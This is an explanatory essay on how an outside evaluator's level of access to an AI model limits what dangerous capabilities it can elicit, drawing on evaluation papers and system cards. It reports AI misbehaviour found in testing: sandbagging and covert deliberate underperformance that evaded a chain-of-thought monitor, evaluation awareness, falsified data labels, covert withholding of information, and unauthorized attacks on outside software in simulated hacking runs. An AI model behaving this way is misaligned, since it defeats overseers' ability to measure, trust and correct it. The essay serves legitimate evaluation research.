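# How an evaluator's level of access limits what it can elicit from an AI model

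## What evaluators can see and change, and why it bounds what they find

Developers of large AI models increasingly let outsiders test those models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. These external evaluators include government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and research organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research. Companies and governments use the results when judging whether a model is safe to release. But an evaluator can only use the methods that the developer's access arrangement allows. Getting a model to show the most it can do on a task is called elicitation, and the elicitation gap is the difference between the score an evaluator obtains and the best score anyone could get from the model.

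*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports two scores for gpt-oss, an OpenAI model that anyone can download and modify, on a biology test called Gryphon Free Response. The test asks for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and human experts score roughly 20% on it. The released model scored 0.0 because it declined to answer. After researchers at OpenAI trained away the refusals and gave the model practice in biology and web browsing, it scored above the experts. An evaluator who put the questions to the released model in a chat window would report the first score, while one who had the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) could do the extra training and report the second.

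Even through a chat window, the model could probably have scored above zero. Other models in the same comparison also refused, and the OpenAI team got past those refusals with specially written prompts and repeated attempts. So a low score can reflect the evaluator's limited access, too little effort to elicit the behavior, or the model's own limits, and the score alone is not enough to tell these apart.

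### What there is to see inside a model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score (a logit) for every possible next token, and a standard formula turns those scores into probabilities. Software then picks one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This random choice is called sampling, and it is why the same question can get a good answer on one try and a bad one on the next. The log-probability of a token, or of a string of tokens, is the logarithm of the probability the model gives it.

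The scores come from a network with billions of weights, which are learned in training and then stay fixed. As the network processes a prompt, each layer produces intermediate numbers called activations, which differ from prompt to prompt. A gradient measures how a chosen feature of the output would change if the inputs, activations or weights changed slightly. Training uses gradients to determine which way to adjust each weight. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training a working model further, usually on far fewer examples.

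A person using a chat window sees only the sampled text. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and users often get a summary of it. The full reasoning, before any summary or filter, is called the raw chain of thought.

### Levels of access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, named the levels of access after terms from software testing. Black-box access allows an evaluator only to send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds limited internal information or control, such as token probabilities. White-box access is full access to weights, activations and gradients, including the ability to change them. They also introduced de facto white-box access, in which the evaluator can run any analysis on the model remotely but cannot copy the weights. OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 offered a small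 part of this, since customers could send in training examples while the weights stayed on OpenAI's servers.

The table below follows their list of methods, with amendments from *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

| Method | Black-box | Grey-box | De facto white-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test sets, hand-written prompts, automated prompt search that needs only outputs | yes | yes | yes | yes |
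| Measurement or prompt search with token probabilities | no | usually | yes | yes |
| Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data | no | if the developer offers it | yes | yes |
| Reading activations | no | sometimes | yes | yes |
| Prompt search guided by gradients | no | no | yes | yes |
| Changing activations while the model runs | no | no | yes | yes |
| Fine-tuning towards an objective the evaluator writes | no | no | yes | yes |
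| Copying the weights | no | no | no | yes |

The two papers disagree about how much access fine-tuning requires. Casper and colleagues say it requires at least de facto white-box access. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box access, and only count it as white-box if the evaluator can also choose the loss function, the quantity that training minimizes. Charnock and colleagues' later classification fits practice better, since developers have offered fine-tuning to customers who could not see any of the network's internals.

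"Black-box" also describes only what an evaluator can do at the interface, not which version of the model they are testing. In the scheme of Charnock and colleagues, it can include access to a helpful-only model (a version trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones), snapshots from different points in training, the raw chain of thought, and the ability to turn off the filters that screen inputs and outputs. When CAISI (2026) and UK AISI jointly assessed the cyber skills of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, they compared it with closed American models whose safeguards were off. The public versions have the safeguards on, so a member of the public who ran the same tests on them could well have got lower scores.

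Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box access" for access to information about how the developer built and deployed the model, including source code, documentation, training data, training settings and internal test results. Access to the weights does not provide this information. It can matter a good deal for elicitation, because fine-tuning a large model well depends on settings that a developer may have spent weeks or months adjusting. An evaluator with the weights but not the settings may fine-tune the model poorly and wrongly conclude that it is weak.

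Time is the other constraint, and Charnock and colleagues combine all three (model access, information and time) into Access Levels:

- AL1 is black-box access, in the broad sense just described, with basic information such as the system prompt and the topics left out of the training data, for at least 20 business days.
- AL2 adds fine-tuning on custom data, control over sampling, log-probabilities and the outputs of the safety filters, along with a detailed account of how the developer ran its own tests. The minimum time stays the same.
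- AL3 adds full access to activations, gradients and logits, custom loss functions, a breakdown of the training data and complete internal test reports, for more than 20 business days.

They match these levels to three readings of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Actual arrangements have often fallen short of even the lowest level, at least on time. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had about a week. The three parts also do not substitute well for one another. Log-probabilities can partly make up for a short evaluation period, because they give a steadier estimate from fewer runs, but a complete description of the training data will not reveal a hidden trigger that can only be found by examining the network.

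In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed model. Since then, evaluators have gained mostly other kinds of access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR work with their most capable internal models and read the raw chains of thought. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on-site work by four outside organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one of these assessments, in which six people work inside the company for four months under scoped rules of access. Apollo's team is studying whether models try to subvert oversight rather than what they are able to do, but four months still gives evaluators much more time than a week.

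### Why a score is a lower bound

The effect of access on scores has a simple mathematical form. Let $a$ be a level of access and $M(a)$ the set of elicitation methods it permits. Each method $m$ has an average score $s(m)$ that it would draw from the model on some task. The elicited score at that level is the best of these:

$$E(a) = \max_{m \in M(a)} s(m)$$

Someone who has the weights can do anything that someone with a chat window can do, simply by typing prompts and ignoring the rest. So $M(\text{black}) \subseteq M(\text{grey}) \subseteq M(\text{white})$, and since the maximum over a larger set cannot be smaller,

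$$E(\text{black}) \le E(\text{grey}) \le E(\text{white}).$$

A black-box score is therefore a lower bound on what deeper access would have drawn out. Write $S$ for the score that an evaluator actually reports and $E^*$ for the best score that any method would achieve. The elicitation gap then splits in two:

$$E^* - S = \big(E^* - E(a)\big) + \big(E(a) - S\big)$$

The first bracket is the shortfall caused by restricted access, which the evaluator cannot reduce with more work. The second is the shortfall from permitted methods that the evaluator did not try, or tried badly. Some of the shortfall behind the 0.0 for gpt-oss was probably of this second kind, since anyone with a chat window could have used better prompts.

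The sign is $\le$ rather than $<$, so the gap may be small or zero. In the same OpenAI study, gpt-oss never refused the cybersecurity tests, and extra training changed its score on professional-level hacking challenges by no more than the margin of error. Evaluators have to measure the gap in each case.

The argument also requires the sets of methods to be nested, and in practice they may not be. If one evaluator gets a helpful-only model without token probabilities, and another gets the ordinary model with them, neither set contains the other and the inequality doesn't determine which evaluator will score higher. Also, $s(m)$ is an average, so an evaluator who tries fifty methods and reports the highest-scoring run will overestimate it. The usual remedy is to choose the method on one set of tasks and report its score on another, as Wallace and colleagues did when they held back the professional-level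 challenges for the final test.

Within those limits, a model's success at a task is stronger evidence than its failure. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) observe in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that completing a task proves the model has the capability, but leaves open how much further it could go. Failure doesn't prove that the capability is absent because, as Casper and colleagues point out, a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a black-box system without extra assumptions.

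*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) takes it as widely accepted that behavioural tests give only a lower bound on a model's capability, and adds a further reason based on what the evaluator can perceive. If a model can distinguish everything its evaluator can and more, it can answer as though it distinguished only what the evaluator does, and its transcript will look exactly like a weaker model's. A model cannot fake distinctions it is unable to make, because it must respond the same way to inputs that look identical to it, and an evaluator who can tell those inputs apart will notice after trying both. Behavioural tests can therefore show that a model has a capability but cannot show that it lacks one. The proof makes strong assumptions, namely that the model knows how its evaluator perceives things and can carry out the imitation, so it limits what tests can certify but does not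 predict what models will do. The argument also applies in part to white-box work. Deeper access can raise the lower bound but does not provide an upper bound, because a tool for reading activations cannot rule out a distinction that the tool itself blurs.

These scores can overstate how well a model would do real work. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) gives the example of medical multiple-choice tests, where always guessing raises the score but would lead to worse clinical decisions. A score is therefore a lower bound on the capability that matters only to the extent that the test represents that capability.

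### Limited budgets, and training that teaches

$E(a)$ is the best score over every permitted method, but an evaluator with a fixed budget can try only a few. The reported score $S$ can therefore fall as access grows, even though $E$ cannot. For example, a team with the weights and one week might spend the whole week on a fine-tuning run that fails, while a team with only a chat window spends it writing good prompts and reports a higher score.

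In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, UK AISI tested models with public weights, so in principle it had every kind of access in the table. It did not pursue elicitation specific to those models, and says that its results probably understate their maximum capability slightly. Practical obstacles can also limit what evaluators find. CAISI and UK AISI ran only some of their cyber tests on Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted, and their overall estimate for the model rests on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. Even OpenAI, working on its own model with its own best training methods, listed ways in which it might have fallen short: small training sets, fairly simple tools, and no attempt to restore the biology documents it had filtered out of the original training data.

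Fine-tuning raises a different problem, because it can teach a model a skill as well as reveal one. A person with the weights and unlimited computing power could train the network into a much better one, which would make the definition of $E(\text{white})$ meaningless, so $M(a)$ needs some limit. Wallace and colleagues set theirs by imagining an attacker with technical skill and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They attribute the gains in biology partly to the loss of refusals and partly to increased ability, so hidden capability does not account for the whole rise from 0.0 to the final score.

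Final scores will not separate the two effects, as Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out: a latent skill and an absent one can both start at zero, and both can improve with training. They propose to look at the path instead. Let $\ell_i$ be the model's loss on training example $i$ just before it trains on that example (the loss is minus the log-probability of the right answer), and let $L$ be the finished model's average loss on new examples. The excess description length over $n$ examples is

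$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\ell_i - L),$$

which measures how much usable information the model absorbed from the training data. Take two models whose loss starts at 2.0 and ends at 0.1 (the numbers are invented). If the first improves steadily over ten examples, its sum is about 9.5. If the second improves steadily over 10,000 examples, its sum is about 9,500. The two finish with the same loss, but the first needed little more than a reminder. An evaluator can compute the quantity from ordinary training logs, although it depends on the training procedure as well as the model, and someone still has to decide where revealing stops and teaching starts.

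A small experiment shows how fine-tuning can reveal knowledge a model already has. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Lu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on entries from the Gene Ontology, a standard catalogue of what genes do, and held some entries back. Of the 379 held-back entries they tracked, the model went from wrong to right on 22 during training, disproportionately ones for which it had shown traces of the answer before fine-tuning.

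The importance of this distinction depends on who will be able to train the model. Anyone can fine-tune gpt-oss, so a risk estimate should include skills that a determined attacker could teach it. If a closed model's developer offers no fine-tuning, a score that includes newly taught skills would overstate what users could get from the model.

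## The case that querying the right version of the model is enough

If users can only send prompts to a closed model, an evaluator who does the same is testing it the way people will use it. Most defences of black-box testing start from this idea, and Cen and Alur (2024) develop it most carefully in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. Writing about audits of AI systems in general, from hiring software to chatbots, they argue that black-box access is the minimum any meaningful audit needs, but not that it is always enough.

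### Why start from queries

Cen and Alur compare four things a developer could show an auditor: the training data, the training procedure, the structure of the model without its weights, and the finished model. Developers can get many different models from the same data, procedure or structure, and those models may differ in accuracy, fairness and almost anything else. An auditor can still find warning signs in the first three. Around 2017, for instance, Facebook's ranking formula gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes, which spread emotional posts, and Cen and Alur think an early look at the formula might have made the company reconsider. But an auditor has to test the finished model to learn how it behaves, and sending queries is the least intrusive way to do that.

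Black-box access has been compared to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing it and also inspecting every part. A crash test works whatever engine the car has, and a black-box test still works after a developer changes the model's architecture. An evaluator can also give models from several companies the same tasks and compare their scores, provided safeguards are on for all of them or off for all of them. The tests can be run before release and can cover situations that have not come up yet. Since the weights never leave the developer's servers, the evaluator cannot leak them.

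Cen and Alur add that this kind of test works better on AI than on people. An auditor who checks a firm's hiring managers for discrimination has to gather them all and hand them sample applications, and the managers can hide their real preferences. They write that black-box results on an AI system, by contrast, are guaranteed to be faithful to how it behaves in practice. That seems right for a program that scores job applications, but it is too strong for recent language models. METR (2026) observed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment, and a model that recognises a test can behave differently in it, as the hiring managers could. Cen and Alur themselves leave open the problem of ensuring that audit evidence reflects the system in use.

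### Google's claim about source code

Companies have used similar reasoning to argue against deeper access. The 2021 draft of the European Union's AI Act allowed authorities to demand the source code of high-risk systems. Google told the European Commission that "there will always be better methods for verifying the performance of an AI system" than direct access to source code, and gave input/output auditing as its example. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated, citing Google's submission to the Commission's public feedback site, "Consultation on the EU AI Act Proposal".

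The claim is partly right. A language model's source code describes how to train and run the network, but what the network can do depends on its weights, so reading the code is a poor way to find out whether it can, for example, plan a cyberattack. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) argues that code audits may suit AI products badly because the auditor would also need the training data, and because it is hard to work out from code how a system that keeps learning will behave. But it also argues that more access lets auditors learn more and carry out more kinds of audit. Google's sentence compares queries only with source code, so it gives no reason to prefer queries to fine-tuning or to reading activations.

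Like Google, the Polish business association ZPP and its co-signatories objected to the source-code requirement. Their *Joint Letter on AI Proposal* (2021) called it "not proportional" as drafted, an objection to the burden that has little bearing on which test works better. Officials later narrowed the requirement, apparently for yet another reason. According to the news report *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI’s source codes*, internal documents that the law professor Kristina Irion obtained show that the Commission's trade department pressed for changes and that the restriction was based on a digital trade agreement.

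Two years later, in another lobbying paper, Google (2023) opposed using computing power, training data or user numbers to decide which models are risky. It preferred performance tests, partly because they "take account of safety measures". That makes sense for a regulator who wants to know what a product will do in its users' hands. It is a drawback when measuring capability, because safety measures can lower a model's score, as when gpt-oss scored 0.0 by refusing.

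### Taking the safeguards off

A stronger version of the view avoids this problem. In this version, the developer gives the evaluator a helpful-only model, switches off the filters and shows the raw chain of thought, all of which still counts as black-box access.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a practice close to this. By default, outside testers get models that are ready for the public, and OpenAI provides deeper access when an evaluation needs it. For GPT-5, organisations working on biology and cybersecurity tested the model with and without its safety measures, and several others could read its reasoning directly. OpenAI also asked subject experts to try their own biological scenarios from beginning to end on helpful-only versions of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, and to score how much the model would help someone like themselves and a novice.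 OpenAI does not say that such access is always enough.

OpenAI's account of testing gpt-oss contains a good argument for giving evaluators only query access to the right version of a model. To estimate the worst that gpt-oss could do, OpenAI had to run large fine-tuning experiments, and it says that few organisations outside the major labs have the equipment and expertise for that. So it invited outsiders to review its methods and results instead of repeating the work, and changed the final fine-tuning process after their comments. Similarly, someone with a model's weights could train the refusals away to make a helpful-only version, but the developer knows the right settings and will probably do it better. On this view, an evaluator who can query the developer's version gets the main benefit of white-box access without needing the skills to use that access.

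How much of the elicitation gap this closes depends on why the score was low.

A helpful-only model deals with refusal, but it doesn't bring out skills that the model has only in part or that would emerge only with training in the subject, as with gpt-oss in biology. The helpful-only version is also trained separately, so it may differ from the product in more than its willingness to answer. In Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, the system prompt gave the model a goal and the testers recorded how often it reported a false value. The release version of GPT-5 did so in 3% of runs and the helpful-only version in 93%. When the testers emphasized the goal more strongly, the figures were 21% and 99%. These figures measure honesty rather than ability, but they show that an evaluator can't assume the two versions are alike in other respects. It would also be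 unwise to rely on the helpful-only version's own report of whether it had finished a task.

Switching off the filters has no such side effect, since they are separate from the model. With them on, the model might write a good answer that the evaluator never sees. Casper and colleagues point out that someone with ordinary query access cannot study the filters separately from the rest of the system, so a blocked answer can look like an inability to answer. Removing the filters settles that question, but a model trained to refuse will still refuse, so the evaluator needs both changes.

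Reading the raw chain of thought helps the evaluator find out why an attempt failed, though it doesn't raise any score by itself. If a model fails a hacking exercise because it misread the instructions or gave up after a tool returned an error, the reasoning may show the mistake when the final answer doesn't. The evaluator can then reword the task or fix the tool and try again. The reasoning may also show that the model was holding back on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped establish that the model was probably not sandbagging. The review also caught many cases of cheating that would have inflated the raw score.

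Querying is enough only if the model writes down what matters. If a developer has trained a model to produce reasoning that looks acceptable, the model may have learned to leave out the revealing parts, and an evaluator can't rule that out by reading more of its reasoning. METR's confidence in its GPT-5 results rested partly on OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR now asks developers for evidence on whether training may be suppressing signs of worse misbehaviour. So even at its best, the query-only approach needs some information that queries can't supply. Even with raw reasoning and a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI called "railfree", METR could not get a robust capability estimate, because the result depended so much on how it counted cheating.

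### Average behaviour and worst cases

Cen and Alur offer a way to decide when an auditor needs more than queries. They write a requirement as a function $g$ of the system $f$, where the system complies if $g(f) \le 0$. A fairness rule might say that the selection rates of two groups, $r_1$ and $r_2$, may differ by at most $\eta$:

$$g(f) = |r_1 - r_2| - \eta$$

An auditor can estimate both rates by submitting a suitable sample of applications, and a larger sample improves the estimates. New York City's law on automated hiring tools concerns rates of this kind, and Cen and Alur doubt that it calls for anything stronger than black-box access.

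A rule about the worst case looks similar on paper:

$$g(f) = \max_{x \in S} \ell(f(x), x) - \eta$$

Here $S$ is a set of possible inputs and $\ell$ measures how harmful the system's output is. One sufficiently harmful answer shows that the system fails the rule, but no number of harmless answers alone can show that it passes. Questions about dangerous capabilities are mostly of this second type. They are even harder to answer because the maximum also runs over things an evaluator cannot try with queries, such as further training.

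The conclusion then depends on what the evaluator presumes at the start. If the evaluator presumes that the model lacks the capability, a failed attempt to elicit it leaves that presumption in place, and the developer has no reason to offer more access. If the evaluator presumes that the model has the capability, the developer has to provide enough evidence to overturn that presumption, and may want the evaluator to look deeper. Cen and Alur make this point about employers, who under the first kind of presumption do best by releasing as little hiring data as they can. The same transcripts could therefore be enough for a regulator that presumes the capability is absent, but far too little for one that presumes it is present.

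### What users can do later

The argument that users have only queries is strongest for a closed model on the day of its release, but even then it needs a qualification. Casper and colleagues note that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using the internals of an open model, then transferred them. Users with only a chat window can therefore use prompts that nobody would have found through one. This is one reason Casper and colleagues think white-box audits are more useful for finding problems, even in a system that the developer will only ever offer as a black box.

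After release, the gap between the product and the model can widen. Users have months to find better prompts and build better tools, while an outside evaluator may have had only a week. To account for this, the evaluator needs more time or a generous margin for error, but not necessarily the weights. The developer may also start selling fine-tuning, or someone may steal the weights. A thief can run the model without its filters immediately and remove its refusals soon after. Testing an unfiltered helpful-only model covers the loss of filters and refusals, but it doesn't cover a thief who trains the model in new skills.

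### What would show that queries are enough

In the notation of the previous section, let $E_h(\text{black})$ be the best score that queries alone can draw from the unfiltered helpful-only version. The view is right if

$$E(\text{white}) - E_h(\text{black})$$

is reliably small, with a fixed limit on how much training counts as elicitation. It doesn't have to be zero. Suppose a developer has promised extra protections for any model that scores 60% on some test (the numbers are invented). If queries draw out 20%, a gap of ten points makes no difference to the decision. At 55% it makes all the difference, and at 65% nobody needs deeper access, because the model has already shown the capability.

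The most direct evidence would come from comparing two equally skilled teams working on the same helpful-only model with the same time and budget, one limited to queries and the other also free to fine-tune the model and work with its activations. If their scores on held-back tasks matched across many models and subjects, the case for queries would be very strong. Researchers could run the same comparison on model organisms, where they already know what is hidden in the model. So far the gpt-oss results support the view that queries are enough in cybersecurity and count against it in biology.

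Outsiders can't run that comparison on closed models without the access in dispute. Developers could do the fine-tuning half for them, by fine-tuning the model as hard as they can and publishing the result next to the score that outside evaluators got from queries. They would have to repeat this for new generations of models, since a small gap between the two scores for one model is weak evidence about a successor that is better at recognising tests.

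## The case that outside evaluators need the model's internals

At the start of 2024, every publicly known outside audit of a leading closed model had relied on queries. In a paper that year, Casper and colleagues argued that such audits would miss too much and that auditors needed deeper access. They built on earlier work, including a 2023 report by Benjamin Bucknall and Robert Trager on the access outside researchers need. Three of the paper's authors worked at Apollo Research, which returned to the subject in 2026 with an argument about models that can tell when they are being tested.

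### The 2024 argument, almost three years on

The older argument starts from the premise that evaluators can't test every possible prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{100}$ prompts just 20 tokens long, so evaluators have to guess which ones matter. Casper and colleagues point out that these guesses tend to miss jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) and backdoors (hidden triggers that switch on a behaviour). The premise still holds. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of the flagship model it released in September, describes the capability results as a lower bound because other prompts, longer runs or further training might reveal more capability.

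It is less clear that access to internals solves the problem. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who suspects that a model panders to its users' politics. With only queries, the auditor can look for pandering in the model's answers, but access to activations also lets the auditor test whether a classifier can use them to tell conservative users from liberal ones. If it can't, that is decent evidence that the model won't pander on untested prompts. But a large model's activations very probably do encode a user's politics, and then the test provides little evidence either way, since the model may have the information without acting on it. It is also hard to see what the equivalent test would be for a broad skill such as planning a cyberattack.

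Another premise, that auditors can't test the parts of a system separately through queries, has weakened now that some developers switch off the filters for outside evaluators. Refusals can still make a score ambiguous. On a 60-question test of hands-on biological knowledge, GPT-6 Astra scored 63.33%, or 90.00% if every refusal counts as a right answer, and the expert baseline of 80% lies between the two. A helpful-only version would narrow that range without requiring access to the model's activations, so this premise is now mostly a reason to ask for that version.

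Casper and colleagues also warned that results depend on the evaluator's choice of prompts, and that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. By 2026, evaluators also had to worry that the model would recognise the test and adjust its behaviour by itself.

### Models that recognise a test

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), written with the AI auditing nonprofit AVERI, is about this second worry. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use and adapt its behaviour. A model with this ability that is also capable of deception could behave well in every test and badly afterwards. An evaluator who could only query the model would see the good behaviour and be unable to find out how the model would have acted if it had believed the situation was real.

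Apollo had already run into this problem with Claude Opus 4.6. It received an early version on 24 January 2026 and another two days later. According to Anthropic's system card for the model, Apollo found no egregious misalignment but declined to give a formal assessment because the model's outputs so often included statements that it was being tested. In June, Anthropic reported that such statements were significantly more common with Claude Sonnet 5 than with earlier models.

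Apollo had three days to test GPT-6 Astra and could read its raw chain of thought for two of them. At the maximum reasoning setting, the model voiced awareness of being tested in 50.6% of samples. It rarely misbehaved. In one simulated research task, it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo did not treat the low rates as substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because the model often suspected a test and Apollo had little time. Apollo also could not compare the two models' awareness of being tested, because it had no access to Sol's reasoning.

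Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour, which the evidence above does not establish. They edited the written reasoning of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, and measured how often it took covert actions, such as deliberately withholding task-relevant information. Apollo reports that removing thoughts about being in a test raised the rate from 13.2% to 24.2%, while inserting such thoughts lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. The starting rates differ, presumably because the first comparison began with reasoning that mentioned a test and the second with reasoning that didn't. If so, removing the thoughts raised the rate almost to the 24.5% seen when o3 had no such thoughts, and inserting them lowered the rate about halfway to the 13.2% seen when it had them on its own.

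This is good causal evidence, though it covers only one model and one kind of misconduct. It also supports asking for less than white-box access. Apollo and OpenAI needed to read o3's raw reasoning and write into it, which ordinary queries don't allow, but they didn't need activations or gradients.

### Suspicions the model doesn't voice

Activations matter if a model can suspect that it is being tested without writing this down. Anthropic looked for such suspicions in Claude Mythos Preview, using audits in which an AI system put the model through invented scenarios. The researchers first removed transcripts in which the scenario itself mentioned evaluation. A tool called an activation verbaliser then turned the model's activations at the start of each of its turns into a short English description. A grader checked these descriptions for signs that the model took the situation for a test.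 The researchers also graded what the model wrote.

They found no sign of awareness in 83.0% of turns, ambiguous signs in 9.4%, and clear signs in 7.6%. The clear signs appeared only in the activations in 6.5% of all turns, only in the text in 0.8%, and in both in 0.3%, according to a chart in the system card. In one scenario the model refused to help buy weapons-grade uranium and wrote about the dangers of nuclear proliferation, while the verbaliser described a "safety evaluation context with escalating user manipulation".

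These rates come from the verbaliser, although Apollo credits them to both the verbaliser and probes, which are simpler detectors that look for one direction in the activations. Anthropic also built a probe, but found it noisy and only weakly correlated with the verbaliser's judgements.

The split also gives a rough idea of how much the verbaliser misses. It flagged only about a quarter of the turns in which Mythos Preview expressed suspicion in its output, which were about 1.1% of all turns. The verbaliser read the activations only at the point just before the answer began, so it could easily miss a suspicion that formed later. Unspoken awareness may therefore be more common than 6.5%. False alarms seem rare, at least in ordinary work, as the verbaliser flagged seven of about 2,700 turns of real coding inside Anthropic.

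Anthropic found less evidence that the awareness mattered. Alignment scores were not obviously different in scenarios that provoked a lot of it, such as threats to shut the model down. In an earlier version of the model, the researchers also suppressed activation directions associated with testing and monitoring. Misaligned behaviour rose modestly, mainly because the model became more willing to help with misuse, and the effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. Even then, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 did without the intervention.

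Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a similar difference between activations and text in six models with public weights. They derived a direction in each model's activations from 16 pairs of prompts, one telling the model it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. At each model's best layer, this direction ranked a benchmark question as more test-like than a real conversation over 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to an honesty benchmark contained no sign of evaluation awareness.

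The prompts with the strongest internal signal were hardly more likely to produce a stated suspicion. The correlation stayed below 0.19 in every model, and in four of the six its peak was lower than with a random direction. This could mean that the models represent suspicions that don't appear in their output, or that the direction measures something other than suspicion. It may partly track style, since benchmark questions don't read like ordinary chat.

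### Correcting for awareness without internals

The Mythos Preview findings don't support a claim as broad as Apollo's, that evaluators must assume evaluation awareness is always present and materially affects any black-box result. Some partial remedies also don't require access to activations. OpenAI, for instance, replayed 54,218 real coding tasks from its own staff with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, simulating the tools. Astra took 53% fewer seriously misaligned actions than Sol. The reduction was about 57% when OpenAI excluded every case in which either model had expressed awareness of being tested, so expressed awareness doesn't explain the improvement.

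An outside evaluator could do the same with the raw chain of thought and realistic tasks, though the developer would have to share the tasks. The method can't remove cases where the model suspects a test but doesn't say so. The reasoning can also be hard to interpret. In one of its training experiments, OpenAI found that a model's reasoning about graders became so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether it thought it was in an alignment test.

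Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. In simulated hacking exercises that UK AISI ran on Astra, the model attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and UK AISI could not tell how much this influenced the attacks. If Astra attacked only when it had correctly concluded that the environment was simulated, the result is much weaker evidence about what it would do outside a test.

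### From conduct to capability

Nearly all of this evidence concerns conduct, meaning whether a model lies, breaks rules or helps with misuse. Capability tests are different. A multiple-choice question about virology is obviously a test question, and a model that recognises it as one may simply answer as well as it can. Let $q$ be the share of attempts in which the model recognises the test, $s_1$ its average score on those attempts and $s_0$ its average score on the rest. If the two groups of tasks are equally hard, the reported score is

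$$S = (1-q)\,s_0 + q\,s_1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s_0 - S = q\,(s_0 - s_1).$$

A high rate of awareness therefore doesn't by itself show that the score is too low, which happens only if the model holds back when it recognises a test. If recognising the test makes no difference to effort, $s_0 = s_1$ and the error is zero even when the model recognises every test. If the model tries harder, that helps an evaluator who wants to measure its best performance.

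The size of the underestimate depends heavily on $q$, the rate at which the model recognises the test. As a hypothetical worst case, a model might score 40% overall but zero whenever it recognises the test. If $q$ were 7.6%, the rate from Mythos Preview, the model's score without awareness would be about 43%. If $q$ were 50.6%, the rate from Astra, it would be about 81%. Both rates come from tests of conduct, and the rate in a capability test could be anywhere up to 100%.

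Apollo Research found in its tests of GPT-5 that the model would sometimes underperform to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a long-term goal, so misconduct can lead to a low capability score. To measure how well models can hide such underperformance, OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge. Each model's score fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told them to avoid detection, a monitor reading the chain of thought caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's.

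For capability testing, this is the best evidence that query access plus the raw chain of thought is not enough, because the case for queries relies on that reasoning to reveal a model that deliberately underperforms. The evidence is still incomplete. OpenAI's researchers told Astra to underperform, which showed that it can do so covertly but not whether it ever does so unprompted. They also didn't test whether activations would have revealed the underperformance, though OpenAI lists activation monitoring among the alternatives it is investigating.

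A more direct test would be to run a dangerous-capability evaluation while suppressing the model's awareness of being tested, and again while suppressing random directions as a control. If the score rose only when awareness was suppressed, the model had probably been holding back. An unchanged score would be harder to interpret, because steering can damage a model. Heidari and colleagues found that strong steering made one model return empty answers, and Anthropic kept its steering weak to avoid garbled output. Neither group measured capability in its steering experiments.

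### What Apollo and AVERI propose

Apollo and AVERI want a minimum standard of access for outside evaluators: the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, versions of the model with reduced safeguards, the relevant tools and the activations. Governments could set this standard through guidance on what counts as "state of the art" under the EU's AI Act, or through the rules for buying AI for high-stakes public use. The evidence supports some items better than others. The o3 experiment supports letting evaluators read and edit the reasoning, and the Mythos Preview results support giving them access to activations. Apollo and AVERI offer no comparable evidence for fine-tuning, so it needs a different justification.

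They also ask for steerable endpoints. If a company suppresses evaluation awareness in its own safety tests, it should give outside evaluators an interface that lets them do the same. The company wouldn't have to hand over the weights. Evaluators would also want to try random directions alongside the company's chosen ones, as Anthropic did, to check that any change came from suppressing evaluation awareness and not from steering in general.

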